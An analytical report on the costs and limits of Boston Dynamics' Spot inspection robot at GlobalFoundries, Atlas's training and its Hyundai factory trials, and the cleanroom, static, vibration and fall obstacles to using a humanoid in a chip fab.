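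PC Gamer puts the price of a Spot robot at around $75,000, though the article appears to date from the early period at Burlington, so the price may have changed. At that price, two robots cost $150,000, or about $170 for each of 875 inspection points. If GlobalFoundries doubled the number of points without buying another robot, the cost would fall to about $85 each. These figures leave out software and upkeep, but they show why a plant that already has Spot would want to give it more work. Fixed sensors would cost less only if each one were very cheap to buy and install.

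The comparison changes if it includes the number of readings. A fixed sensor that reports once a minute takes 2,880 readings in the two days between Spot's visits. Nearly all of them are unnecessary for a bearing that wears slowly, but if a fault develops in an hour, only the fixed sensor's readings are likely to help.

How often Spot would catch a fault depends on how long the equipment shows signs of trouble before it fails. If a fault can begin at any time, the chance that at least one visit falls within this warning period is its length divided by the time between visits, up to 100%. The table compares Spot's estimated average time between visits in Singapore with a shorter one.

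| Warning period before failure | Chance of a visit in time, one visit every two days | Chance with a visit every eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.3% | 2% |
| 1 hour | 2% | 13% |
| 12 hours | 25% | 100% |
| 2 days | 100% | 100% |
| 3 weeks | 100%, with about 10 visits | 100%, with about 60 visits |

These figures are upper limits because the camera also has to detect the fault and the plant needs time to respond. If technicians need four hours to arrange a repair, a fault with 12 hours' warning has to be found within the first eight, and the chance of catching it in time on the two-day schedule falls from 25% to 17%.

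The robots seem to have time for more frequent rounds, which help with faults that develop over about half a day. Extra rounds do little for faults that develop in minutes, so mobile sensors suit Burlington's slowly changing equipment but not everything in a fab.

GlobalFoundries uses both methods. Evertiq reports that the new control centre in Singapore combines data from the plant's equipment with data from patrolling robots, which carry thermal cameras, gas detectors, and vibration and acoustic sensors. The report does not name the make of these robots, so Spot may not carry all of these sensors. GlobalFoundries expects to collect more than one million data points from facilities equipment once it has extended the system to its other sites. A single pump can supply several data points, such as its speed, power use and on-off state, so the total can't be compared with Spot's 875 inspections.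 The plan to collect so much equipment data does show, however, that the company has not chosen robots as a general replacement for fixed instruments.

The robots in Singapore send their data to the control centre in real time, according to the same report. This shortens the delay between a reading and an alert, but not the time between visits to a pump.

### A break-even calculation

Spot pays for itself if the labour and downtime it saves in a year are worth at least as much as it costs. At the break-even point:

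(labour hours saved × hourly labour cost) + (downtime hours avoided × cost of an hour's downtime) = (robot price ÷ years of service) + yearly software, support and repairs + (hours spent running the system × hourly labour cost)

GlobalFoundries has not published these values. The example below uses PC Gamer's price, the estimated workload in Singapore and assumptions for everything else.

| Item | Value | Basis |
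|---|---|---|
| Two robots | $150,000 | PC Gamer's price, doubled |
| Years of service | 5 | Assumed |
| Software, support and repairs | $40,000 a year | Assumed |
| Staff time to run the system and check alerts | 500 hours a year | Assumed |
| Labour | $50 an hour | Assumed |
| Time for a technician to take one reading, including walking | 1 minute | Assumed |
| Downtime of the affected machines | $20,000 an hour | Assumed |
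| Readings by Spot | 150,000 a year | Singapore total, scaled up to a year |

The robots then cost $30,000 a year, software and support $40,000, and staff time $25,000, for a total of $95,000. Checking false alarms would take about half of the staff time if they occurred at the rate in the earlier example and each took ten minutes.

The labour saving depends on how many of these readings technicians would have taken without Spot. They might have taken fewer than 90,000, because a plant may start to measure things more often once it has a robot.

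| Readings technicians would otherwise have taken | Labour saved in a year | Downtime Spot must prevent in a year to break even |
|---|---|---|
| All 150,000 | $125,000 | None |
| One a week at each of 875 points | About $38,000 | Just under 3 hours |
| None | $0 | 4 hours 45 minutes |

If every Spot reading replaced one taken by a technician, Spot would pay for itself through labour savings alone. If technicians used to make the round only once a week, Spot would also have to prevent almost three hours of downtime to break even. Neither target looks difficult for two robots that monitor hundreds of machines, but the result depends heavily on the assumed cost of downtime. Many pumps serve a single machine, and other machines may be able to take over its work temporarily. If an hour's stop cost $2,000 instead of $20,000, Spot would have to prevent more than 28 hours of downtime in the weekly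 case.

If each Spot cost $150,000 instead of $75,000, the plant would need to avoid only another hour and a half of downtime a year to break even, at $20,000 an hour. If each manual reading took a minute longer, the downtime it needed to avoid would fall by slightly more than that. Timing the technicians' present rounds and looking up the cost of recent breakdowns would therefore help a buyer more than negotiating a discount.

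The formula also leaves out the value of wafers that a failed pump would have ruined. In Boston Dynamics' Burlington video, Adrien Plouffe hoped that Spot's data would "prevent scrap events" of this kind. A single prevented loss could be worth more than a year of saved labour. The formula omits some costs too, including setting up the first routes and repairing Spot if it falls down a flight of stairs. PC Gamer points out that a stumble can be expensive whether or not the operator has switched on obstacle avoidance.

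### Results from other customers

In a retrospective on Spot's uses, Boston Dynamics also credits the robot's routine patrols with helping J-POWER, a Japanese electricity company, avoid equipment failures and downtime at its Onikobe geothermal plant. This claim is stronger than a count of inspections because it concerns an outcome, but it comes from the seller and includes no figures. As in Singapore, we would also need to know which faults Spot found and whether the plant's own instruments or staff would have noticed them in time.

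A result from a geothermal plant would also be hard to apply to a fab, because the cost of a manual round depends on how far staff have to travel and how many are already on site. A fab has technicians in the building day and night, so a robot saves them a walk through the basement, whereas at a remote plant with a small staff it might save a long drive.

Some of Spot's other work should be judged by safety, not by hours or downtime. The same retrospective describes its use by a Dutch military bomb disposal service that deals with 2,000 to 2,500 suspicious packages and explosives a year. The robot lets people stay farther away, so it might be worth its price even if it were slower than a human. International Business Times reports that Boston Dynamics also makes a safety argument for industrial inspection and claims that Spot collects data more consistently than people do on manual rounds.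 Safety could matter in a sub-fab with hot surfaces and hazardous gases, but the companies have given no figures for injuries or exposure there.

The claim about consistency is easier to test. Spot and several technicians could each read the same unchanged gauges on ten different days, and the plant could compare how much each one's readings varied.

The best evidence so far that Spot is worth its cost at GlobalFoundries is the company's decision to use it at two more sites. Its managers can see the repair records and invoices, and after more than four years with Spot at Burlington, they are unlikely to be basing the decision on a demonstration. Published savings would still be stronger evidence. Subhani reports that GlobalFoundries regards AI in robots and other machines as a major market for its chips, so the company has a reason to be seen using such robots even if the savings in its own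 plants are modest.

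## What is Atlas, and what has it done in a factory so far?

Boston Dynamics builds Atlas to pick up, carry and sort parts in factories and warehouses. It has a much shorter working record than Spot. Its first reported test at a customer's plant took place at Hyundai in October 2025, and the companies have not yet reported any Atlas doing regular production work.

Boston Dynamics has used the name Atlas for several robots. Popular Science's *Oh good, the humanoid robots are working on their own* describes the older Atlas as a 330-pound (150 kg) research robot that could do backflips. Boston Dynamics replaced it in 2024 with a smaller electric model, and presented the product version on 5 January 2026 at CES, a technology fair in Las Vegas. The first factory results came from a research model tested at Hyundai, which differs slightly from the product version that customers will get. According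 to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*, the research model was 1.75 metres tall and the product version is 1.9 metres.

### The production robot

Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) gives these figures:

| Feature | Boston Dynamics' figure |
|---|---|
| Height and weight | 1.9 m, 90 kg |
| Reach | 2.3 m |
| Degrees of freedom | 56 |
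| Lifting capacity | 50 kg briefly, 30 kg sustained, 20 kg with one hand |
| Battery life | 4 hours, or 2 hours with heavy lifting |
| Battery change | 3 minutes, by the robot itself |
| Charging time | 1.5 hours |
| Operating temperature | −20 to 40 °C |
| Protection rating | IP67 (sealed against dust and brief immersion in water) |

The sheet doesn't define "reach". 凤凰网's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026) reports it as arm span, but it could also mean the height of the highest shelf Atlas can use.

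A degree of freedom is one independent way a joint can move. A knee that only bends and straightens has one, while a shoulder that can also swing sideways and twist has three. Many of Atlas's joints also turn further than a person's. CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot* shows the robot twisting its arms, head and torso through 360 degrees and getting up from the floor using only its feet. In a tight space, such joints could let Atlas move a part from a shelf in front of it to a trolley behind it without taking a step.

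A battery charges in less time than Atlas takes to empty one, even with heavy lifting, so each robot needs only one spare. With a three-minute battery change every two hours, Atlas would have power for 120 of every 123 minutes, or about 98% of the time, not counting the walk to the charging station. It would work for at most that share of the time, since a robot with a full battery may still drop a part or wait for help.

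Atlas can work autonomously, or a person can control it remotely with a virtual reality headset (teleoperation) or steer it with a tablet. A video of Atlas carrying a part is therefore hard to interpret unless the viewer knows which mode the robot was in.

### A hand for using tools

On 1 October 2026, Boston Dynamics showed a new hand for Atlas. According to heise online's *Three-finger gripper*, the previous hand had three fingers, including a swivelling thumb, with touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palm. The new hand has four fingers. According to Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026), it has 13 degrees of freedom, up from seven, with four in the thumb and three in each of the other fingers.

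The extra joints matter because a finger needs at least three independent joints to move its tip freely in three dimensions. Every finger of the new hand has that many, but the old hand had only seven degrees of freedom, too few to give each finger three. Boston Dynamics says it designed the old hand to grasp objects and the new one to manipulate them. Screwing on a nut, for instance, requires fingertips that can roll the nut while pressing on it from both sides.

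Boston Dynamics published the Atlas specifications before it showed this hand. If the 56 degrees of freedom listed there include those of two older hands, a robot with two of the new hands would have 68.

Pressure sensors cover the fingertips and palm of Atlas's hand. The joint motors also move easily when something pushes on a finger, so the robot can judge the force from its effect on the joint, even when an object hides the fingers from the cameras. Europa Press reports that the hand can carry more than 45 kilograms, over twice the specification sheet's limit for one-handed lifting. That limit therefore probably comes from the robot's arm or balance.

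Фокин (2026) reports in *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца* that engineers fastened their little fingers to their ring fingers for a day to test whether they needed them. They decided that the benefit of giving Atlas a little finger did not justify three more motors.

In the company's video, Atlas fits a bit into an electric drill, grips the handle, presses the button and drills a hole in a piece of wood. *드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고… 현대차 '아틀라스' 손의 진화* (김, 2026) also describes it turning a small nut onto a bolt, spinning a drumstick and moving two golf balls around in one hand. These movements are difficult for a robot, and the drill was designed for people. But the reports don't include the number of attempts, and Фокин describes the transfer of skills from simulation to the real hand as first experiments.

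The durability of Atlas's hands is also uncertain. In *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, Dave Lee (2026) quotes an article from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, in which Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behaviour at Boston Dynamics, calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off". According to the magazine, hands that pack every human function into a human-sized shape tend to be fragile, expensive or both. In response, Boston Dynamics left out a finger, used one type of motor throughout and made the motors replaceable. This should make repairs easier, but the company would need to publish how long a hand lasts in daily use to show that it has solved the problem.

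### How Atlas learns a task

Atlas has sorted car roof racks at Hyundai. Consecutive cars on an assembly line may be different versions that need different racks, so someone has to take the racks from storage and arrange them in the order the cars will arrive. Carmakers call this parts sequencing.

The plant's software already stores the order, so Atlas does not have to learn it. Boston Dynamics says Orbit, the program that manages its robots, can connect Atlas to such systems. Atlas can also use a barcode scanner, which could confirm that it has the right part. It still has to learn to find a rack among others, pull it out without catching it on the shelf, carry it and set it down in the correct slot. Boston Dynamics' general methods suggest how this training would work.

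Atlas learns from simulations and from people who demonstrate tasks using virtual reality headsets or motion-capture suits, according to The Decoder. With a headset, an operator moves the robot's arms through the job while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and operator's commands. The operator repeats this with racks in different positions to vary the examples. A motion-capture suit records a person doing the job with their own hands. This is quicker for the person, but software must then adapt the movements to Atlas's different proportions and joints. Boston Dynamics wanted the new hand to differ as little as possible from human demonstrations, which should make the conversion easier.

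**A model learns to imitate them.** The recordings become examples that pair what the robot saw, and what it had been told to do, with the operator's next movement. In the simplest form of this training, a computer adjusts the model to reduce its average error:

error = average of (predicted movement − operator's movement)² over all recorded moments

This formula can produce a bad path when an operator does the same task in different ways. If the operator sometimes passes a post on the left and sometimes on the right, the average of the two paths has the smallest error, but it goes straight into the post. A method called diffusion policy avoids this. The model starts with a random series of movements and uses the camera images to correct it in small steps until it arrives at one plausible path. RoboticsTomorrow's *Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute Announce Partnership to Advance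 Robotics Research* (2024) credits the carmaker Toyota's research institute with groundbreaking work on this method. The partners aimed to build a model that handles many tasks and takes both images and language as input, so that it could sort roof racks or empty a box depending on the instruction.

**Atlas practises balance in simulation.** When Atlas lifts a long roof rack off a shelf, the weight pulls the robot forwards. Atlas can learn to cope with this through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and receives a score for each result. It might gain points for staying upright and following the intended path, and lose them for slipping or hitting the shelf. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage. Developers also vary the conditions, because a robot that has practised with only one weight and one floor may fail on another. 김 lists motor force,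 friction, object shape and outside impacts among the things Boston Dynamics simulates for the hand. In February 2025 Boston Dynamics also partnered with the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, to apply reinforcement learning to Atlas.

It is unclear how Boston Dynamics divides the work between imitation learning and reinforcement learning in the production robot. In its joint project with the Toyota Research Institute, one learned model directly controlled the whole robot and treated hands and feet almost identically. Earlier humanoids with similar skills usually had one system for walking and balance and another for the arms. A single model can coordinate the arms and legs so that, for example, the robot steps back while pulling a rack from a shelf.

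**Developers test the result and add examples.** The demonstrations used to train a model by imitation mostly show the task going well. If the robot grips a rack a few centimetres too far to one side, the rack hangs at an angle that may not appear in any demonstration, and the next movement may make the error worse. Trainers can record recoveries from such mistakes and train the model again. The company says that once one Atlas has learned a skill, customers can copy it to all their other Atlas robots.

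Boston Dynamics says that it can customise Atlas for an application in less than a day. This may be realistic for adapting a skill that Atlas already has, for example to a new storage layout. It is probably too optimistic for a new kind of work, since the company's training centre in Georgia began pilot operations in June 2026 and was still training Atlas to sort parts in September.

### What Google DeepMind is meant to add

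On the day it presented the production robot, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to combine DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models with Atlas. The goal is for humanoids to do many different industrial tasks, starting in the car industry. The two companies had not yet begun their joint research. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics models will power Boston Dynamics' Atlas* reports that the research would take place at both companies with a new fleet of robots, and that DeepMind had already hired Aaron Saunders, Boston Dynamics' former chief technology officer.

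Van Houten says in *Our robotic future* that the models should give Atlas better perception, reasoning and tool use. This might help with the roof racks. A model trained only on demonstrations with undamaged racks has no example of how to handle a cracked one. A Gemini model has learned from a much wider range of pictures and text, so it may detect the crack and infer that the rack should not go to the assembly line. It might also follow a new spoken rule, such as leaving the top shelf alone, without more demonstrations.

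Using Gemini on Atlas is so far mainly an aim. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, said in a statement carried by Pipeline that her team wanted to "explore what's possible" with Atlas. The clearest public result of Boston Dynamics' work with DeepMind is still Spot's use of Gemini to interpret inspection pictures, which involves no handling of objects. Reports on Atlas's new hand and on the Georgia training centre do not credit Gemini with any of the work they describe, and the companies do not seem to have published a test comparing Atlas with and without Gemini.

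### Demonstrations

Boston Dynamics has shown Atlas doing factory-like work since 2024, when it released a video of the electric robot moving engine covers autonomously. The company chooses the task, setting and recording for such a video. The video shows that the robot can do the job at least once, which is useful to know when the job is new, but not whether it succeeds 50% or 99.9% of the time.

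The Toyota Research Institute's demonstration is somewhat stronger evidence because researchers interfered while Atlas was working. They closed the lid of a box and slid the box across the floor, and the robot adjusted, which a fixed sequence of movements could not have done. But the researchers chose when and how to interfere, and a real warehouse may produce problems they did not think of.

Stage shows can also mislead viewers about which machine they are seeing. At the CES launch in January, Boston Dynamics unveiled the production Atlas but used the prototype for the live demonstration.

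### Roof racks at Hyundai

Atlas's first reported factory work was in October 2025 at the Metaplant, Hyundai's car plant near Savannah, Georgia. In a parts warehouse there, the research model sorted roof racks for the assembly line without human control. CBS filmed the work for its programme 60 Minutes. On its Atlas product page, Boston Dynamics calls the work the first customer pilot and describes it as field testing on real sequencing tasks.

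This goes further than a laboratory demonstration because the parts and the job came from a working plant. But CBS News' *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory* reports that Boston Dynamics invited the programme to watch and that Atlas was still learning. Neither Boston Dynamics nor Hyundai seems to have published how many racks Atlas sorted per hour, how often it made a mistake or how often someone had to step in. Hyundai, the customer, also owns Boston Dynamics, so its willingness to host the test is weaker evidence about the robot than an outside buyer's would be.

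### The training centre in Georgia

Hyundai has since set up the Robotics Metaplant Application Center (RMAC) on the same site for Atlas to practise in. Pilot operations began in June 2026 and full operation on 22 September, according to *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026). The first tasks are preparing materials for delivery within the plant and sorting parts into assembly order.

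The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes scenes from a documentary that Boston Dynamics made with Hyundai and Bloomberg Media Studio. They take place in a centre set up like a factory, with car bodies, shelves and workbenches. The centre is separate from the assembly line, so mistakes there don't delay production. Atlas bends down to a car, grips a wheel with both arms and lifts it. It also moves parts from a workbench and works around a vehicle with a second Atlas, while researchers watch monitors beside them.

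People were still controlling the robots when the centre opened. 凤凰网 reports that trainers there operate Atlas remotely. Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics vise un déploiement de 25 000 Atlas* (2026), a machine-written summary of another outlet's article, also describes operators guiding the robots through parts logistics, sequencing and the storage of bulky components.

Teleoperation is a normal way to collect demonstrations, and the centre is training Atlas for more than the roof-rack sorting it did autonomously in October 2025. Pictures from the centre are therefore not evidence of autonomous work unless the companies say the work was autonomous. The reports don't establish whether the production Atlas has yet repeated the roof-rack job without an operator.

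Lee's report on the opening gives no speed, success rate or number of interventions, and nor do the other accounts of the centre. These figures matter because small differences in reliability add up over a shift. If moving one part takes five steps, from finding it to setting it down, and Atlas succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it would complete about 95% of the parts (0.99⁵). At 60 parts an hour, someone would have to deal with about 24 failures in an eight-hour shift. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, there would be about two failures, but the difference would be hard to see in a short film.

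Atlas could be too slow for the job even if it made no mistakes. A line that builds 60 cars an hour needs one set of racks a minute, and a robot that took 90 seconds per set would finish only 40 an hour. Hyundai could use a second robot or give Atlas a head start, but either would raise the cost.

### Hyundai's schedule

Hyundai plans to put Atlas into regular use at the Metaplant in 2028, beginning with parts sequencing. The later steps are targets too:

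| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Research model sorts roof racks | Done, as a field test |
| June 2026 | Training centre begins pilot operations | Done |
| September 2026 | Training centre opens fully | Done |
| 2027 | Centre moves to a building about ten times as large | Planned |
| 2028 | Atlas starts parts sequencing at the Metaplant | Planned |
| 2030 | Atlas begins to assemble parts | Target |

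The order of the tasks makes sense. When Atlas puts a roof rack on a trolley, an error of a centimetre or two may not matter, and if it works ahead of the line, a person has time to correct a mistake. Fitting a part to a car may require lining up a bolt with its hole to within a millimetre, and pushing too hard can damage the thread. A failure during fitting can also stop the line. The new hand should help with this work, but Atlas still has to show that it can use the hand accurately all day.

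Reports differ on how ambitious the 2030 target is. 凤凰网 and Lee describe it as extending Atlas's work to parts assembly, and Lee adds that Boston Dynamics wants to move gradually into strenuous jobs with repetitive movements and heavy components. Le Fil Robotique goes further, describing fully autonomous assembly and heavy work by 2030. The more modest version is safer to rely on, since a few assembly tasks at one plant would meet it.

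GlobalFoundries intends to start testing Atlas in early 2027, about a year before Hyundai expects to use it for routine sequencing. Unless Hyundai moves faster than planned, Atlas will have no record of sustained production work when GlobalFoundries chooses the robot's first task. Boston Dynamics tells prospective customers to expect a training stage at their own site before they adopt the robot, so some of the teleoperation and repeated practice now under way in Georgia may also have to happen in a chip plant.

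## What work could a humanoid do in a chip plant, and what stands in the way?

GlobalFoundries has not named a task for Atlas. The most likely candidates are jobs that people still do by hand. A modern fab has fewer of these than most factories because machines already carry the wafers.

### What is already automated

In a 300 mm fab, wafers travel in closed plastic boxes called front-opening unified pods, which usually hold 25 wafers each. Small vehicles on a ceiling track carry the pods between machines, so nobody has to touch them on the way. A vehicle stops above a machine, lowers a hoist and lifts the pod. At the next machine, it sets the pod down on a shelf called a load port. The machine opens the pod, and a robot inside the machine takes out the wafers.

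*Trajectory-Initialized Neural Double Q-Routing for Large-Scale Overhead Hoist Transport Systems* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a track of this kind with 608 destinations, 100 to 200 vehicles and between one and two new transport tasks every second. At one task per second, 100 vehicles would each have to finish a delivery every 100 seconds to keep up. A humanoid that took three minutes to fetch, carry and put down a pod would make 20 deliveries an hour, so matching those 100 vehicles would take 180 humanoids.

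Overhead transport vehicles queue at junctions and busy machines. Some wafers can wait only a limited time between two steps, for example because a freshly cleaned surface begins to react with the air. Yin, Tu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning-Assisted Congestion-Aware Route Scheduling for Semiconductor Fab Material Control Systems* that long queues can break these limits and threaten the yield, the share of chips that work. They used transport records from a display-panel factory to predict congestion and choose routes accordingly. In simulation, this cut the average delivery time by 16.4%. A 300 mm fab may therefore be able to speed up deliveries with better software, without a new kind of robot.

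Weight was one reason to automate. A full 300 mm wafer carrier weighs about 16 pounds (7 kg), compared with 8 pounds for a 200 mm one, according to Jefferson and Willbrandt's *Reducing labor requirements for 300 mm factories with intrabay automation* (1999). Their employer, Intel, considered the heavier carrier an injury risk and planned to automate all transport within the bays, the rows of machines in a fab. Jefferson and Willbrandt also reported that automating this transport saved labour and kept machines busier with 200 mm wafers, so older fabs had a reason to do it too.

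KUKA's *automation breathes new production life into old chip making fabs* (2023) names low ceilings and unsuitable layouts as a major obstacle to automating 200 mm fabs. A KUKA manager quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs* recommends wheeled robots, which KUKA sells, for such buildings. Muratec's *200mm Wafer Transport* advertises overhead systems for 200 mm wafers, so the limit is the building, not the wafer size. The machines can also be an obstacle. According to Semiconductor Digest's *New tools and fabs demand 300mm automation optimization*, many 200 mm machines have load ports on which an operator places an open cassette, a rack without a closed box around it.

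Burlington is a 200 mm fab, so people may do more of the carrying and loading there than in Dresden or Singapore, but GlobalFoundries has not published how much they do. Unautomated work is probably harder to find at its 300 mm fab in Singapore. The World Economic Forum gave that fab an award for advanced manufacturing, and GlobalFoundries says it has introduced more than 60 "smart manufacturing" solutions there since 2020.

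### Candidate jobs

The forces and distances here are rough estimates for typical equipment.

| Job | Grip and force | Precision | Judgement | Possible cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving carts and spare parts | Two hands; about 30 newtons to keep a 150 kg cart rolling | Centimetres | Choosing the right part and a clear route | Damaged part or a collision with a machine |
| Loading wafer carriers | Two hands, kept level; 4 to 9 kg | Millimetres | Little, if software assigns the machine | Up to 25 wafers broken or wrongly processed |
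| Exchanging gas cylinders | Rolling 50 kg or more; firm, measured turns of a wrench | Less than a millimetre at the fitting | Confirming the gas, the flushing and the seal | Toxic or flammable leak, evacuation |
| Exchanging chemical containers | Rolling a drum or lifting a canister; locking a coupling | About a millimetre | Confirming the chemical and the seal | Burns, a spill or the wrong chemical in the supply |
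| Turning valves | One hand; tens of newtons | About a centimetre on the handle | Knowing which valve to turn, and when | Loss of cooling or gas at a running machine |
| Helping with maintenance | From holding a lamp to lifting a panel | Centimetres down to a tenth of a millimetre | Different in every job | Injury, a longer stop or a dirty machine |

Moving carts and spare parts is the closest match to Atlas's training at Hyundai. A cart with good wheels can be kept moving with a force of only about 2% of its weight. Stopping it is harder because a 150 kg cart outweighs the 90 kg robot and will pull Atlas along if it brakes too late. An error usually does little harm as long as the route avoids production machines.

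Wafer carriers are light enough for Atlas, and pins on the load port of a 300 mm machine guide the pod over the last few millimetres. An open 200 mm cassette needs more care, because the wafers sit loose in their slots. If the coefficient of friction between wafer and slot is 0.2, meaning that a force of one-fifth of the wafer's weight is enough to slide it, the wafers start to slide when the cassette tips forward by about 11 degrees. They also slide if the robot decelerates at more than 2 m/s², for example by stopping from a 1 m/s walk in less than half a second. A person can tip the cassette back a little so that the wafers rest against its closed side, and Atlas would have to learn to do something similar.

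Rare accidents could determine whether loading cassettes is worth automating. Suppose Atlas loaded 200 cassettes a day and saved three minutes of a worker's time on each. At $50 an hour, that would save $500 a day. If Atlas dropped one cassette in 10,000, and each held 25 wafers worth $1,000 apiece, it would lose $25,000 every 50 days. That averages $500 a day, which would cancel the saving unless people drop cassettes just as often.

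Changing gas cylinders is harder. A full steel cylinder often weighs more than 50 kg, the most that Atlas can lift even briefly, so the robot would have to roll it or use a trolley. Before anyone opens the connection, nitrogen has to flush the old gas out of the pipe. If each flush leaves a fifth of the gas behind, ten flushes leave about one part in ten million (0.2¹⁰). Many plants automate the flushing, but workers still undo the fitting, change the cylinder, insert a new gasket and tighten the joint by hand. A small scratch on the sealing surface can cause a leak.

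Some of these gases are poisonous, and others catch fire on contact with air, which is a good reason to keep people away from them. But a robot that failed halfway through the job would leave a person to deal with an open connection, so Atlas would need to be very reliable before it made the work safer.

Chemical containers raise a similar problem. *Robotic chip-scale nanofabrication for superior consistency* (2025) describes a robotic arm in a research cleanroom and argues that automation greatly reduces people's exposure to substances such as hydrofluoric acid. The arm's chips were also more consistent. For one width of superconducting component, average electrical resistance varied by 2.1% between the robot's chips, against 7.2% between chips made by three people, though a single expert might have matched the robot. The study supports using robots around dangerous chemicals, but its arm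 worked at a laboratory bench and didn't have to walk to a drum, connect it and walk away.

Turning a valve takes little strength. If a valve needs 10 newton-metres of torque and has a 15-centimetre handle, the hand must push with about 67 newtons, roughly the weight of a 7 kg object. Choosing the right valve is harder, because a sub-fab can have rows of similar handles and closing the wrong one may cut off cooling to a running pump. Atlas could scan a label and ask a technician to confirm. A small electric motor would be simpler for a valve that staff turn every day, but a robot makes more sense for hundreds of valves that each need turning once or twice a year.

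Maintenance includes too many different jobs to hand over to a robot all at once. A technician who replaces a vacuum pump may have to disconnect pipes, roll out a machine weighing hundreds of kilograms and deal with toxic residue inside. Atlas might begin by fetching tools, holding a lamp or supporting a panel while the technician makes the decisions. *From Production Logistics to Smart Manufacturing* (2025), a proposal for a new robot competition, suggests similar work for humanoids, such as moving tool containers and opening drawers. At Burlington, where the equipment changes slowly, such skills might stay useful for years.

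### How clean is a cleanroom?

Standard ISO 14644-1 ranks cleanrooms by the number of particles in a cubic metre of air. A lower class number means cleaner air:

maximum particles per cubic metre = 10ᴺ × (0.1 ÷ D)²·⁰⁸

N is the class number, and D is the smallest particle size counted, in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). For class 5 and particles of at least 0.5 micrometres, the formula gives 10⁵ × (0.1 ÷ 0.5)²·⁰⁸, or about 3,520. Each class allows ten times as many particles as the one below it, so class 3 allows about 35. Ordinary room air, at roughly class 9, may contain 35 million.

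These limits allow a rough estimate of how many particles a robot could shed. In many cleanrooms, filtered air flows from the ceiling to the floor. At 0.45 metres per second, 0.45 cubic metres of air pass through each square metre of floor area every second. The estimate assumes that this air arrives free of particles and that whatever the robot sheds mixes evenly into the air flowing through one square metre. Each second, the robot could then release about 1,600 particles of at least 0.5 micrometres and stay within class 5, but only about 16 in class 3. Real particles don't mix so evenly, so a worn elbow joint directly above a wafer could do damage even if the average concentration was acceptable.

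Atlas has many joints that could wear and shed particles. Its IP67 rating covers only dust and water getting in, so GlobalFoundries would need to test separately for particles coming out before using it near wafers. For such a test, testers run the machine in a room at least one class cleaner than the one it is meant for, so that the particles they count can only have come from the machine.

A team at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, assembles accelerator parts in a cleanroom because tiny particles can spoil their performance. According to the team's paper, *First Cobotic-Assisted String Assembly of PIP-II SSR2 Cavities at Fermilab* (2026), people become the main source of contamination because workers clean every part before it enters. That is an argument for robots, but the team also warns that an adjustable tool with six degrees of freedom is never completely free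 of particles. Atlas has at least 56 degrees of freedom. Fermilab's designers try to put sliding and threaded parts at the bottom, away from the work, but a humanoid's shoulders and elbows are often above the object in its hands.

A fabric cover could catch some of these particles, as a cleanroom suit does for a person. But it would also trap heat and rub at the joints, and gloves might make the touch sensors in Atlas's fingers less sensitive.

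*Parametric Operator Inference to Simulate the Purging Process in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) lists wafer transfer, worn equipment and airborne particles among the causes of contamination, and treats particles from the manufacturing process itself as the hardest to avoid. Atlas would have to be clean enough not to add much to the contamination already there, and how clean that is depends on how the fab protects its wafers. Unlike open cassettes, closed pods keep out most of the particles a passing robot sheds. A 200 mm fab with open cassettes may therefore have the most loading work for Atlas and also the strictest need for a clean robot.

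### Static, vibration and falls

Walking can build up an electric charge, and a discharge can destroy a circuit. People feel a shock only at about 3,000 volts, while some electronic parts fail at about 100. Cleanroom workers wear conductive footwear that lets the charge drain into the floor. Atlas would also need conductive soles and an electrical path from its fingertips to those soles.

A moving robot also disturbs the air. At 0.45 metres per second, clean air takes about four seconds to sink from the top of Atlas's head to the floor. A robot walking at one metre per second moves faster than the sinking air and drags air sideways behind it. People do the same, so the robot should be compared with a worker of similar size. It could be worse than the worker if its cooling fans blow air towards the wafers.

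Vibration matters because the machines that print patterns on wafers have to align them to within a few millionths of a millimetre. A 90 kg robot probably shakes the floor about as much as a heavy person, but the vibrations from steps at a constant pace could build up if they match a frequency at which the floor naturally vibrates. Each step would also shake the wafers in the robot's hands. In *Track‐robot for Wafer Fabrication Intrabay Handling*, Cardarelli, Pelagagge and Granito (1993) paid particular attention to vibration in their track-mounted wafer-handling robot because it could harm the wafers.

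Chemicals could damage the robot and injure the people who repair it. Acid vapour can corrode electrical contacts. After a spill, technicians would have to clean Atlas before they could safely touch it, and they might miss liquid in a joint or under a cover. The Decoder reports that Atlas's limbs can be exchanged in under five minutes, so a splashed arm need not put the whole robot out of use.

A fall is probably the most expensive accident in a narrow aisle. If Atlas's centre of mass drops 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 700 joules, as much as a 9 kg wafer pod dropped from eight metres. In an aisle 1.2 metres wide, a robot 1.9 metres tall would hit something if it fell sideways. It might dent a panel, break a gas line or stop a machine with wafers inside. Atlas also needs power to balance, so cutting the power in an emergency could make it fall.

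Nexithon Technologies argues that a robot that stops and asks for help is less of a problem in a car plant than in a fab that runs around the clock. The difference depends on the job. If Atlas stops while carrying spare parts from a storeroom, a technician can take over in either kind of plant, but the delay could be costly if it stops with its arm inside a chip-making machine.

### Sub-fab or cleanroom?

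A first trial in the sub-fab would keep Atlas away from the wafers, and staff at Burlington and Singapore are already used to Spot. But pipes that Spot walks under may be at the height of Atlas's head. Some of them carry poisonous gases, and if Atlas fell against a pump, it could stop production upstairs.

At a 200 mm fab, Atlas could be useful for loading machines in the cleanroom, which usually has better light and a flatter floor than the sub-fab. It would first have to pass tests for particles and static, and it would work beside the most expensive equipment in the building. Moving one robot between the two areas would be a poor compromise, since staff would have to clean it thoroughly each time it came up from the sub-fab.

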